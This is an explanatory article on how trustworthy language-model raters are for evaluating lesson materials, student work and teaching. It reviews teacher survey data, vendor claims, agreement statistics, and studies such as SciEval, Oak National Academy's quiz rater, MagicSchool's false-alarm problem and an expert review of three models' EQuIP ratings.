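# Trustworthy AI for evaluating and developing lesson materials: transparency, teacher judgement and equity

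## What AI evaluates in classrooms and what trust in it requires

AI evaluation in education is the use of computer systems, today mostly language models, to judge the quality of lessons, student work or teaching. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, which lets it follow written instructions and answer in ordinary prose. Given a lesson plan and a list of criteria, it returns a score and a paragraph of reasons within seconds. Teachers, publishers and school authorities have begun to use such scores, but deciding what to do with them is difficult because the explanations are equally fluent whether the scores are right or wrong.

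### Three things to judge

A model rater is a language model that scores or comments on schoolwork or teaching. It can evaluate three quite different kinds of thing.

One thing AI evaluates in classrooms is instructional materials: the lesson plans, units, tasks, quizzes and texts that teachers teach from. A science teacher might paste a two-week unit on floating and sinking into a model and ask whether students investigate anything or only read about it. The model might return a score of 1 out of 3, with a comment that the only experiment comes after the explanation.

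AI also evaluates student work. For example, a pupil writes four sentences on why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one. The model gives the answer three marks out of four and comments that it never mentions heat leaving the hand.

AI also evaluates teaching itself. A teacher records a lesson, software transcribes it, and a model counts forty questions from the teacher, six of which invited more than a one-word answer.

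The consequences of a mistake depend on whether AI is evaluating lesson materials, student work or teaching. A bad rating of a unit can mislead every class that uses it, but there is time to catch the error before the first lesson. A wrong mark affects one child, and often no second reader checks it. A comment on teaching concerns the teacher's own practice and may affect their career if a head teacher reads it. The evidence available to the AI also differs. A unit is more or less complete on the page, whereas a lesson transcript leaves out raised hands, facial expressions and what happened the day before. A model's good record with essays is therefore weak evidence of how well it will evaluate lesson plans.

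Drafting lesson materials is related to evaluating them, because a person or a program should check each draft. If a teacher asks a chatbot for ten quiz questions on fractions, the chatbot writes the questions without evaluating them. The teacher must decide whether they are correct and fit what the class has covered.

### How many teachers use AI, and for what

In the United States, teachers' use of AI jumped in 2025 and has barely moved since. Education Week (2026), a newspaper for American schools, put the share of teachers who used it at 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The polling company Gallup found almost the same share among 2,232 public-school teachers in spring 2025, with 32% using AI tools at least weekly and another 28% less often. A year later, Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found a share of 62% among 545 teachers, with a margin of error of five points.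 In October, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reported Gallup's newest figure, 59%. The polls differ in wording and in whom they reached, but *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also reports that educators' use held steady over the past year.

British figures are higher. Kenney, in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*, describes a June 2026 YouGov survey in which eight in ten of 1,033 UK teachers reported using AI for their work. For England, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* uses data from Teacher Tapp, an app that asks teachers three questions a day. In late 2025, only 12% of the teachers on the app had never used AI for schoolwork. The OECD's *Teaching for today’s world* makes the widest comparison, using a 2024 survey of lower secondary teachers. About one in three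 had used AI at work, with fewer than 20% in France and Japan and around 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Given how fast American use rose the next year, the international average is probably well out of date.

Teachers who use AI use it mostly for drafting. Among those in the Ipsos poll who had used it, 69% had made study guides, quizzes or classroom materials with it and 52% had planned lessons or units. Only 15% had used it to grade or give written feedback, which is about 9% of all the teachers polled. The gap is wider in Britain, where 76% of teachers who use AI make lesson resources with it and 8% use it to mark or grade. Ipsos did not include rating a lesson or commenting on one's own teaching among the possible answers, so the poll does not measure how common those uses are.

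The share of teachers who "have used" AI also overstates how routinely they use it. In Wespieser's data, 54% of users turn to AI for lesson planning, yet only 14% of teachers had used it for their most recent lesson, and almost all of those had used it only in part. But these surveys may miss some AI judgement, because a teacher whose reading software scores answers in the background might not think of that as using AI.

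### What sellers claim and what they can show

Much of the AI that teachers encounter comes in products that schools buy. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (September 2026) examines what ten sellers of such products say in public. EdReports, which has reviewed American curricula since 2015, chose four of the biggest publishers, three mid-sized ones and three companies that started out digital. It catalogued their AI features and the claims they made for them, but did not test any products.

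Every company tells buyers that AI supports teachers and does not replace them, and nearly every one uses a variant of "trusted by teachers". EdReports could almost never work out from public material how anyone had measured that trust.

Companies offered little evidence about the AI features themselves. One company in ten cited third-party findings on student outcomes for its AI tool specifically. Two named an independent evaluator of their AI feature, but one of those evaluations was a certificate for bias and transparency, which does not cover teaching quality. Several cited membership of industry alliances such as TeachAI, which publish shared principles but do not evaluate products. More often, companies cited research on an older product to which they had since added AI, sometimes on the AI product's own page. A trial of a maths programme from before a chatbot was added does not show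 whether the chatbot explains fractions well.

Buyers also struggle to find out which AI model a product uses. None of the companies that sell tutoring or writing support clearly named the underlying model on its own site, and EdReports could identify only two through outside searches. A product built on another company's model inherits that model's strengths and weaknesses. Without knowing the model, a school may also not know when a supplier has switched to a different one and last year's tests of the product no longer apply.

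Outside evaluators have made more progress on risk than on instructional quality. Existing frameworks and certificates mostly cover privacy, safety, bias and whether products work together. Common Sense Media, an organisation that rates media and technology for children, had reviewed more than 2,800 products on a 14-point scale of learning potential before it paused those reviews in January 2026 to concentrate on the dangers that AI products pose to children. Some newer projects focus on instruction. The organisation Accelerate pairs AI learning tools with outside researchers, Boston University runs independent evaluations for developers who volunteer, and the company Learning Commons supplies developers with automatic raters that score a model's output during development. However, EdReports found no standard way to compare products on whether their AI features strengthen learning or keep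 a curriculum coherent.

Part of the difficulty is practical. A feature that writes a new reading passage for each pupil is harder to review than a privacy policy because its output keeps changing. A passage can also be good in itself but not fit the order in which the course builds up its ideas.

Ten companies are a small, hand-picked sample, and evidence that a company keeps private would not have turned up. EdReports also has a stake in the findings because it reviews materials itself. But a school district choosing a product sees roughly what EdReports saw and has to decide on that basis. Teachers also get little help from administrators. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers in February and March 2026, in which only 18% had formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI tools, 48% had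 informal guidance and 34% had none.

### Rubrics, and the one for American science lessons

Reviewers already use rubrics to judge the quality of lesson materials. A rubric is a list of criteria with a described scale, so that different reviewers look for the same things and mean the same by a score of 2. A leading example for science lessons in the United States is EQuIP (Educators Evaluating the Quality of Instructional Products). Reviewers use it to rate lessons and units against the Next Generation Science Standards, which a group of states and science organisations published in 2013. Under these standards, students learn core ideas (matter consists of particles) together with scientific practices (building a model, arguing from evidence) and concepts that apply across fields (cause and effect). An EQuIP reviewer checks, for example, whether students work to explain a real phenomenon,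 whether activities combine ideas, practices and concepts, and whether the unit lets the teacher see what students have understood. The reviewer usually scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and records the evidence for the score. A unit that opens with the definition of density and closes with a worksheet would score low on phenomena, even if its science were accurate. Researchers now have language models rate lesson materials with rubrics too, as in the SciEval benchmark, and ask experts to assess the results, as in one review of three models.

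### Trust and trustworthiness

The slogan "trusted by teachers" blurs the difference between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is a teacher's readiness to act on the system's judgement. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system merits that readiness for a particular task and particular students. A teacher can have too much trust or too little. Accepting a polished but mistaken rating that the teacher would have rejected after an independent look is what researchers call over-reliance. A teacher who ignores a sound comment on a quiz because a chatbot once invented a reference misses useful feedback.

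Surveys measure teachers' trust in AI only indirectly. Among the teachers in Wespieser's data who do not use AI, 56% cite doubts about the reliability of its information and just 19% cite a lack of confidence in learning to use it, so they mostly doubt the tool rather than their own ability. Many who do use it are lukewarm. In the Ipsos poll, 72% of users thought AI had improved their teaching materials at least a little, but only 9% of all teachers thought its effect on schooling was positive, while 40% thought it was negative. Kenney reports that in Britain the share of teachers who expected to use AI more in the coming year fell from 68% to 47% between one survey and the next. These surveys cannot show whether teachers' doubts are justified.

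Zhai and Crippen (2026), in *Charting the Future of AI-supported Science Education*, set out eight principles for trustworthy AI, which a committee of researchers developed with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The principles are fairness, privacy and data security, human oversight, beneficial use, robustness, respect for human values, transparency and accountability. For automatic scoring, Zhai and Crippen call for transparent rubrics, continuous validation and human oversight of the results. All eight principles are reasonable, but a vendor could endorse them and change nothing, so each one needs a test that a system could fail. A test of fairness, for instance, would at least compare scoring errors across groups of students.

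Zhai and Crippen call their vision "human-centered", meaning that human values and agency come first. Human-centred design is narrower. It is a process in which designers start from users' needs, involve users in the design, and test successive versions with them.

The designers of a tool that rates lessons, for example, would begin by watching teachers choose and adapt units. They might learn that few teachers care about the total score and most want to know which activity to fix. They would develop a first version with a handful of those teachers, then let others try it with a few wrong ratings planted among the right ones to see who notices them. A satisfaction survey would not show this. Teachers can help design the tool and like using it but still get inaccurate scores from it, so someone also has to compare its scores with experts' scores.

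### How to measure agreement

The simplest comparison is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same score. If a model and an expert match on 82 lessons out of 100, percent agreement is 82%, which seems high but may be uninformative.

Suppose two raters each give the top score to 90% of lessons and the next score down to the other 10%. Suppose also that they do so independently, as if each drew scores out of a hat without reading a word. Both draw the top score for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the lessons, and both draw the lower one for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. For 100 lessons the expected counts are:

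| | Rater B: top score | Rater B: lower score |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: top score** | 81 | 9 |
| **Rater A: lower score** | 9 | 1 |

They agree on 82% of lessons, and the whole of that agreement comes from their shared habit of handing out top scores.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the agreement that the raters actually reach and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each score. Then

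κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance, and the numerator is the improvement the raters achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. In the example both p_o and p_e are 0.82, so kappa is 0. If the same two raters, with the same generous scoring habits, agreed on 90% of lessons, kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If each gave the top score to only half the lessons, chance agreement would drop to 50%, and the original 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.64. Percent agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the raters spread their scores.

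This plain form of kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad. That is odd on a scale from 0 to 3, where a 2 instead of a 3 is a minor disagreement and a 0 instead of a 3 is a serious one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the difference between the two scores, so differences of one, two and three points count as 1, 4 and 9. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' average squared difference to the average expected by chance.

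Suppose an expert scores 100 lessons from 0 to 3, giving each score to 25 lessons. Model A matches the expert on 80 lessons and mixes up 0s and 1s on the other 20, ten in each direction. Model B also matches on 80 but mixes up 0s and 3s on the other 20, again ten in each direction. Both models have 80% agreement and a plain kappa of 0.73. The average squared difference between the model's and the expert's scores would be 2.5 by chance. It is 0.2 for Model A, which gives a QWK of 0.92, and 1.8 for Model B, which gives 0.28.

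QWK can also hide steady leniency if a study reports no other measure. If an expert gives the scores 0, 1 and 2 equally often and a model always scores one point higher, the two never agree. Plain kappa is then below zero, but QWK is 0.57 because the model puts the lessons in the right order and never misses by much. Such a model could be useful to a publisher who wants to rank drafts from weakest to strongest, but it would mislead a teacher deciding whether a unit is good enough to use, because every score is one point too high.

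None of these numbers has a fixed pass mark, because experts also disagree with one another. If two trained reviewers agree with each other at a kappa of 0.5, a model that reaches 0.5 with each of them does about as well as another reviewer would, but 0.5 is poor if the reviewers reach 0.8 with each other. A model can also agree closely with experts because it makes the same mistakes they do.

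## How a language model scores a lesson against a rubric

To score a lesson, software combines the lesson, a rubric and instructions into a single prompt, and a language model continues the text with a score and reasons. Developers can change the result by rewriting the prompt, choosing or training a different model, or combining several answers into one. Researchers have tried all of these methods on school materials, and the results so far have been weak for whole lessons and better for narrower judgements.

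### From a lesson file to a score

*SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, April 2026) describes the procedure in detail. It introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with reference answers, for rating American science lessons against the EQuIP rubric.

The software extracts the text of a lesson from its PDF file and marks where each page begins. The average lesson is about 5,900 words and 16.5 pages long. Text extraction generally loses the content of pictures, so the model may receive only the caption of a graph that students must interpret. The software then adds the rubric and specifies one criterion to score. There are 13 criteria, so the model processes the same lesson 13 times and scores each criterion without access to its other scores.

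The instructions gave the model the role of an evaluator of materials aligned with the Next Generation Science Standards. They told it to quote word for word, never invent a quotation or page number, and give a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3. They also required the answer in JSON, a format that labels each part so that another program can extract it. The model returns a score, a summary of one or two sentences, and one to three short quotations with page numbers. The prompt in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested three models on 12 science units, also required a suggestion for improvement. For the unit on floating and sinking, the score of 1 might come with a quotation from page 4, where the teacher explains density before anyone has touched the water, and a suggestion to start with the experiment.

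The model writes its answer piece by piece rather than adding up points, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. When it reaches the score, 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have some probability. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of 0, which Li and colleagues used, the model takes the most probable piece. At higher settings the same lesson can get a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next, so developers often average several runs. Clark, Dowland and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Evaluation*, used a temperature of 0.5 and averaged ten runs. They built their rater for Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body in the UK that produces free lesson materials.

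The order in which the model writes the score and its reasons also matters. SciEval's format puts the score before the evidence, so the model has already written the score when it starts on the reasons. Oak's format puts the justification first, which allows the score to depend on it but doesn't guarantee that the justification faithfully reflects how the model reached the score.

### Where the reference scores come from

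SciEval contains 273 lessons with 13 ratings each, or 3,549 ratings. The lessons come from well-regarded developers such as OpenSciEd and BSCS, and the units they belong to already had official EQuIP reviews. Those reviews rate whole units, so two science education researchers had to adapt the ratings to single lessons. For each criterion, they took the score and the reasoning from the review, then looked in the lesson for evidence that supported them. If they found none, they marked the criterion as missing. SciEval records this as a 0, which means "not applicable", not "poor".

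The two annotators initially agreed on 60.6% of ratings for their first 29 lessons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.227, not far above chance. For the middle school unit, kappa was 0.131. In two meetings led by a senior researcher, the annotators discussed their disagreements and settled rules for borderline cases. When they scored the same 29 lessons again, agreement rose to 89.7% and kappa to 0.724. This process, called calibration, adjusts raters until a given score means the same thing to each of them.

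Some of that rise must come from the annotators having just discussed the same lessons. The kappa of 0.858 on 24 lessons that both annotators coded during the main round is better evidence. But it shows only that they consistently traced verdicts an official review had already reached, which is easier than agreeing on the quality of an unfamiliar lesson.

The models received the lesson and the rubric but not the review, so their task was different. A lesson can also inherit a 3 from its unit, even if a careful reader of that lesson alone would have given it a 2. Some of the models' errors in SciEval may therefore come from how the lessons were labelled. It would be useful to know how well a human expert does with only the lesson and the rubric, since that is the fair comparison.

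### Scores close to chance

Li and colleagues tested six small models from 2024 and 2025, and fine-tuned one of them. They measured accuracy (percent agreement), QWK, recall and F1. Recall is the share of lessons with a given reference score to which the model gave the same score. They averaged it over the four possible scores so that a rare score counts as much as a common one. F1 combines recall with precision, which for a score of 2 is the share of lessons the model scored 2 that also have a reference score of 2. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison, based on how often 0 occurs in the whole dataset.

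| Model | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.47% | 24.56% | 21.70% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.04% | 31.16% | 26.54% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.80% | 26.14% | 18.18% | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.95% | 24.20% | 17.82% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.90% | 31.64% | 29.50% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.85% | 25.00% | 17.50% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 49.28% | 30.96% | 26.60% | 0.20 |
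| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fine-tuned on rebalanced data | 45.53% | 38.77% | 38.69% | 0.26 |
| A rater that always gives 0 | 41.8% | 25% | 14.7% | 0.00 |

Judged by accuracy alone, Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the best model in the table. Its other figures are exactly those of a rater that gives every lesson the same score. Suppose a rater does this, and the score happens to be right 53.85% of the time. Recall is 100% for that score and 0% for the other three, which averages to 25%. Precision for that score is 53.85%, so its F1 is

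2 × 0.5385 × 1 / (0.5385 + 1) = 0.70

The other three scores have an F1 of 0, so the average over all four is 0.175. A rater that always gives the same score has the same average squared error as chance would produce, so its QWK is 0.

Li and colleagues also concluded that this model had collapsed towards the most common score, and left it out of their comparison. They also excluded its many incomplete answers. The 53.85% could come from as few as 13 answers, 7 of them correct, though 35 correct out of 65 would give the same figure.

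Llama 3.1 8B has the same problem in a milder form. Its accuracy of 43.80% is the highest among the remaining untrained models but only two points above that of a rater that always gives 0, and its recall is barely above 25%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored too high instead. They hardly ever gave a 0 or a 1, although 41.8% of the reference ratings are 0. A teacher using such a model would get a respectable score and a paragraph of reasons for a criterion that the lesson does not address.

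SciEval contains too few weak lessons to show much about whether models notice them. Among the ratings from 1 to 3, 54.2% are 3s and only 135, or 6.5%, are 1s. The 55 lessons held back for testing can contain only about thirty 1s. Weak lessons are scarce because organisations do not usually publish units that fail a review.

This kind of imbalance lowers kappa between human raters too. In *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context* (2026), teachers mostly agreed on whether a computer-written question was answerable and whether they would adopt it, but kappa was low on both because one answer dominated. Imbalance alone does not explain the low kappa of SciEval's models, because most of them also matched the reference score less than half the time. Adding more bad lessons to the test set would help more than using a better statistic.

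### Whether a longer prompt helps

Li and colleagues wrote three prompts with science education researchers. The longest explained the dimensions of the science standards and included several scored example lessons. The middle one dropped the examples and explanations but kept the professional terms. The simplest had only a role, strict rules about quotation and a fixed format.

Li and colleagues report that the simplest prompt did best. This holds for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose QWK was 0.16 with the simplest prompt, 0.09 with the middle one and 0.11 with the longest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the result depends on the measure. Accuracy rose from 33.29% with either of the longer prompts to 43.80% with the simplest, but F1 fell from 20.62% to 18.18%, and QWK fell from 0.12 with the middle prompt to 0.05. The simplest prompt may mostly have pushed Llama towards giving one score. Li and colleagues used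 this prompt for all their later tests, so they did not test the other models with more guidance.

Their explanation is that long prompts full of technical terms overwhelm small models, which already have 5,900 words of lesson to process. That is plausible, but results from two small models are weak evidence for a general rule. Vernholz, Sims and Treagust (2026) take the opposite approach in *From Time-Saving to Skill-Building*, which describes a feedback tool for trainee teachers whose prompt has 11 dimensions. The tool checks a plan's goals, content, methods, media and attention to what learners already know, compares the plan with the Western Australian curriculum, and checks whether it fits the time available. They have not yet published data on whether the tool works.

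Training the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt's wording. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct by continuing its training on SciEval's examples. They used LoRA, which keeps the model's original numbers fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. Training on the original data raised accuracy by ten points but lowered F1, presumably because the model had learned to favour common scores. They then rebalanced the training set by cutting the number of 0s from 1,181 to 769 and raising the number of 1s from 101 to 303 with altered copies made by translation. After this change, QWK reached 0.26 and recall rose by seven points. That QWK is still far below the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.858 in plain kappa, and the fine-tuned model still gave the wrong score more often than the right one.

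### Quotations from the wrong page

A score is more useful if the teacher can look up the evidence for it. Li and colleagues compared each sentence that a model cited as evidence with the sentences in the reference rationale. A program converts both to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a cited sentence counts as a match if the similarity is at least 0.65. The match rate was 36.04% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 8.63% for GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen's rate to 11.42%, or to 28.42% with rebalanced data. The model that gave the best scores did not find the best evidence.

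This measure ignores page numbers, and Li and colleagues found a problem with them. One criterion for a lesson on hail and rain has a reference score of 3, supported by an activity in which students interpret weather balloon data. The reference places this activity on page 88 of the teacher edition. Both models also gave a 3. The untrained model quoted almost the same sentence as the reference but cited page 2, while the fine-tuned model quoted a related passage and cited page 74. Li and colleagues point out that a teacher could not efficiently check either answer.

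Page numbering may explain part of this. The models worked from single-lesson files with page markers, whereas the reference gives a page in a much longer book, so "page 2" might be right for the file. The fine-tuned model, which cited "Teacher Edition, p. 74", may have picked up the style of the references without any way to determine the page. Either way, a teacher using the book would turn to the wrong page. A developer could fix some of these errors with software that searches the lesson for each quotation and fills in the page, or rejects the answer if the quotation is not there.

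### Teachers' reasons in the prompt

Oak's rater checks the output of Aila, its AI lesson assistant. Clark and colleagues gave it 24 quality benchmarks, of which 19 are scored from 1 to 5 and the other five are answered true or false. They include checks for cultural bias, for Americanisms and for whether a quiz gets harder as it goes on. In this 2024 study, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rated 4,985 lessons. Users had created 2,249 of them with Aila, and Aila had produced the rest without any input from a teacher.

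Quizzes kept scoring low on one benchmark, which checks whether the answers to a multiple-choice question are "minimally different". The wrong answers, known as distractors, should be tempting enough that a pupil has to know the material. To find out whether the quizzes or the rater were at fault, Clark and colleagues had qualified teachers on Oak's staff, with 14 years' experience on average, rate 311 questions and explain their scores.

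The model was much stricter than the teachers. It scored 75% of questions lower than they did, 19% the same and 6% higher, with a QWK of 0.17. A question about what type of government France became immediately after the French Revolution shows why. The right answer was a constitutional monarchy, and the distractors were a democratic republic, an absolute monarchy and a socialist state. A teacher gave it 4 out of 5, objecting only that pupils might not know about socialism at that stage. The model gave it 2, on the grounds that each option was a fundamentally different political structure. It had applied "minimally different" literally, whereas the teacher wanted answers that a pupil might plausibly choose.

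Clark and colleagues sorted the teachers' reasons into themes. Weak questions often had one positive option among negative ones, or a correct answer that repeated words from the question. One quiz asked what the Atacama Desert is known for, and the correct answer, "Being one of the driest places on Earth", was easy to spot because its grammar differed from that of the other options, which were its large rainforest, its snowy mountains and its tropical beaches. Good distractors belonged to the same category as the right answer, had a similar form, or reflected a common misconception. The researchers added these points to the prompt with examples and teachers' scores, and noted that a question could score well without satisfying every point.

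QWK then rose from 0.17 to 0.32, and exact matches from 19% to 27%. The French Revolution question now got a 4. The rater was still stricter than the teachers on 62% of questions, and its typical error was about 1.7 points on a five-point scale (mean squared error 2.95).

The gain is probably somewhat overstated. Clark and colleagues measured agreement before and after on the same 311 questions they had drawn the themes from, and the new prompt included questions from that exercise with their scores. A fresh set of questions would have been a better test. Only one teacher rated each question, so the study couldn't measure how often two teachers would agree. If teachers often disagree about distractors, 0.32 is less poor than it looks. Some improvement still makes sense, because SciEval's annotators needed two meetings to agree on what a score meant, and Oak's revised prompt gave the model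 similar guidance in writing.

Oak's finding seems to conflict with SciEval's, where examples did not help, but the tasks were very different. Oak's rater scored one short question at a time and ran on a much larger model, while SciEval's small models had to find evidence in an entire lesson.

### Which criteria are harder

Li and colleagues also cite *How reliable are large language models in analyzing the quality of written lesson plans?* (Hauk and Soujon, 2025), a study of trainee teachers' lesson plans that drew on a teacher internship programme. According to Li and colleagues, language models came close to human judgements on some criteria but struggled with those that require deeper pedagogical reasoning, such as the coherence of the instruction and the depth of the design. A reader can judge these qualities only by considering the whole plan.

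Quiz questions show a similar pattern. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, published in July 2026, compared three models with a consensus of experts on medical exam questions. Claude and Gemini agreed moderately to strongly with the experts on the level of thinking a question demands and on some rule-based technical flaws. All three models were weak at judging whether a question matched the intended learning outcomes, and Llama did badly throughout. Checking a rule such as "the longest option should not always be the right one" requires only the question, but judging its fit with a learning outcome also requires knowledge of the rest of the course.

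### Tests with newer models

SciEval's models date from 2024 and 2025, and Li and colleagues chose small ones because they lacked the data and computing power to train larger ones. Oak's results come from a 2024 model. Neither is good evidence of what current models can do. There is some reason to expect larger models to do better, since Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, found that models with more parameters agreed substantially with human graders on student work in maths and science, though results varied in English.

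Tests with models from late 2025 and 2026 concern related tasks. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested models in October on classifying what goes wrong for students in maths tutoring conversations. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.597 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.559 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.524 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The two human raters' agreement with each other was 0.588 before they discussed their differences. A newer Gemini model at its maximum reasoning setting scored 0.594, so extra computation did not help. These models are about as close to the consensus as one human was to the other. The comparison slightly favours the models, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's ratings and should be easier to match.

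*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used three copies of Gemini 3 Flash to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5. One watched the video and listed its content and possible errors. Another scored accuracy and coverage from that list alone, and the third played a student with a stated background and scored qualities such as vocabulary and pacing. The system's average error against the consensus of 12 experts was 0.85 points, compared with 0.87 for the median expert.

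That result covers 10 of the original 24 criteria. Dong and colleagues left out several of the others because, in a pilot on good videos, the model gave nearly every video top marks on them. This was sensible, because a criterion on which every video gets a 5 is useless for comparing videos. But it also means that the model's agreement with experts is known only for the criteria on which it could tell videos apart.

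The highest agreement comes from *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a September study of chatbots that teachers had configured. On 232 pairs of human and AI ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, QWK was 0.806 and exact agreement was 76.7%. The researchers had calculated agreement for each criterion and, where it was low, rewritten the rubric, the score descriptions and the output instructions. Oak used the same remedy on longer texts. None of these studies repeats SciEval's test on whole lessons, so how well a current model would do on it is unknown.

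### Keeping a rater calibrated

Clark and colleagues prefer Oak's strict rater to a lenient one because it is more likely to flag real problems. The experience of MagicSchool, a company with far more traffic that sells AI tools to schools, suggests that strictness also has a drawback. MagicSchool uses model raters to look for faults in its tools' output, and *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the staff who had to read them. Over six months the raters reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures.

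When faults are rare, even an accurate rater can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one output in a thousand has a serious fault, and a rater catches every fault but also wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. In a thousand outputs, it will flag the one faulty output and about ten good ones. A reviewer who checks flagged outputs and finds nothing wrong ten times in a row is likely to stop looking carefully.

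MagicSchool's team ran the same rater up to five times and flagged an output only if it failed every run. They chose a model for each of 21 raters from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and relaxed the rubrics so that only clear faults counted. On a test set of 2,482 cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of confirmed faults among them rose from 24 to 43. The share of cases flagged by the rater for shallow answers fell from 54.71% to 0.12%.

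A rater that passes 99.88% of its inputs is close to one that always gives the same score. To check that the raters could still fail something, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 examples of blatant faults, and the final versions of the raters caught all of them. A benchmark like SciEval lacks this check. The check does not show how the raters score mediocre lessons, and the team did not validate the raters against human labels. Softened rubrics suit a company that wants to find serious faults, but they are of little use to a teacher who wants to know which activity in a decent unit needs work.

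A rater can also lose its calibration when its underlying model changes. When a supplier upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual accuracy rater, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, and staff spent time establishing that the products had not got worse. MagicSchool noticed the drop because it was tracking the pass rate. A school that used the same rater without tracking its results might conclude that its lessons were bad.

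## What expert reviewers accept and reject in AI evaluations

An AI rater gives teachers reasons and advice as well as a score. In *Judging the Judges*, published by Peng He and colleagues in early 2026, two experts in science education read every evaluation that three models had written. They accepted or rejected the score, the rationale and the suggestion for improvement separately.

### What the experts reviewed

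He and colleagues chose 12 units in life, physical and earth science from well-regarded programmes, including OpenSciEd and Multiple Literacies in Project-Based Learning. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the units on nine EQuIP criteria, using a scale of 0 (no evidence of quality), 1 (inadequate), 2 (adequate) and 3 (extensive). The researchers gave each model the full text of the criteria and the lesson, and told it to act as a professional school teacher.

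In one sample evaluation, the model assessed a lesson in which third-graders build sculptures that balance on a point. It gave the lesson a 3 on eight criteria and a 2 on relevance, and cited pages for most of its evidence. It also suggested that the teacher invite photos of public sculptures from students' neighbourhoods. An expert rejected two of the model's other suggestions: a class chart for tracking cause and effect over several lessons, and a closing reflection on how the science practices, core ideas and concepts had come together.

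The experts marked each score, rationale and suggestion 1 if they agreed and 0 if they did not, and added comments. He and colleagues report 648 evaluations, but 12 units, three models and nine criteria make 324. The total reaches 648 only if it counts both experts' reviews. The percentages fit a total of 324, since the first expert agreed with 71.9% of the scores, which is 233 out of 324.

### Rejected scores with accepted reasons

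On average the experts accepted 69.6% of the scores, 86.1% of the rationales and 82.5% of the suggestions, but the acceptance rate for scores differed greatly between Claude and the other two models.

| Model | Scores accepted | Rationales accepted | Suggestions accepted | Mean score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 84.7% | 77.2% | 2.806 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 2.182 |
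| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 2.955 |

Claude was much stricter than the other two, and the experts mostly thought it too strict, but they liked its prose about as much as GPT-4o's. Based on the figures, they accepted Claude's reasons but rejected its score in at least 44.6% of cases.

He and colleagues take this to mean that the models identified similar features of a lesson but weighted them differently. That may be right, but the experts' marks do not show whether a rationale supported its score. A sentence such as "students test a design, revise it and test it again" could describe a lesson that deserves a 2 or one that deserves a 3, so an expert could accept it with either score. The 86.1% is best read as showing that the experts seldom found fault with the text. This suggests that Claude's comments on a lesson may be worth a teacher's time even when its score is of little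 use.

Another reason for caution is that the experts may have been approving reasons that the models wrote after giving the scores. He et al. describe a prompt that makes the model reason before it scores, but both the printed prompt and the sample evaluation put the score first.

He and colleagues attribute Claude's severity to Anthropic's training method, which uses a written set of principles to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. They attribute the similarity of GPT-4o and Gemini to training on text, images and sound together. They tested neither explanation, and Claude Sonnet 4 can read images too.

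### A program that always gives 3

The good results for Gemini and GPT-4o look less impressive because He and colleagues deliberately chose units that earlier reviewers had judged to be good. Some carried the official badge for materials that follow the Next Generation Science Standards. Only units with the highest EQuIP rating receive this badge, according to the *EQuIP Rubric for Science*, published by NextGenScience. With such units, a model can satisfy the experts by giving top marks to everything.

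Gemini gave nearly every criterion the top score of 3. Its mean of 2.955 over 108 ratings leaves its total about five points short of the maximum, so at least 103 of those ratings must have been 3s. A program that gave every criterion a 3 without reading the lesson would differ from Gemini on at most five ratings, or 4.6% of them. If the experts reacted to a 3 in the same way whoever proposed it, they would have accepted between 82% and 92% of this program's scores, a range that includes GPT-4o's acceptance rate of 84.3%.

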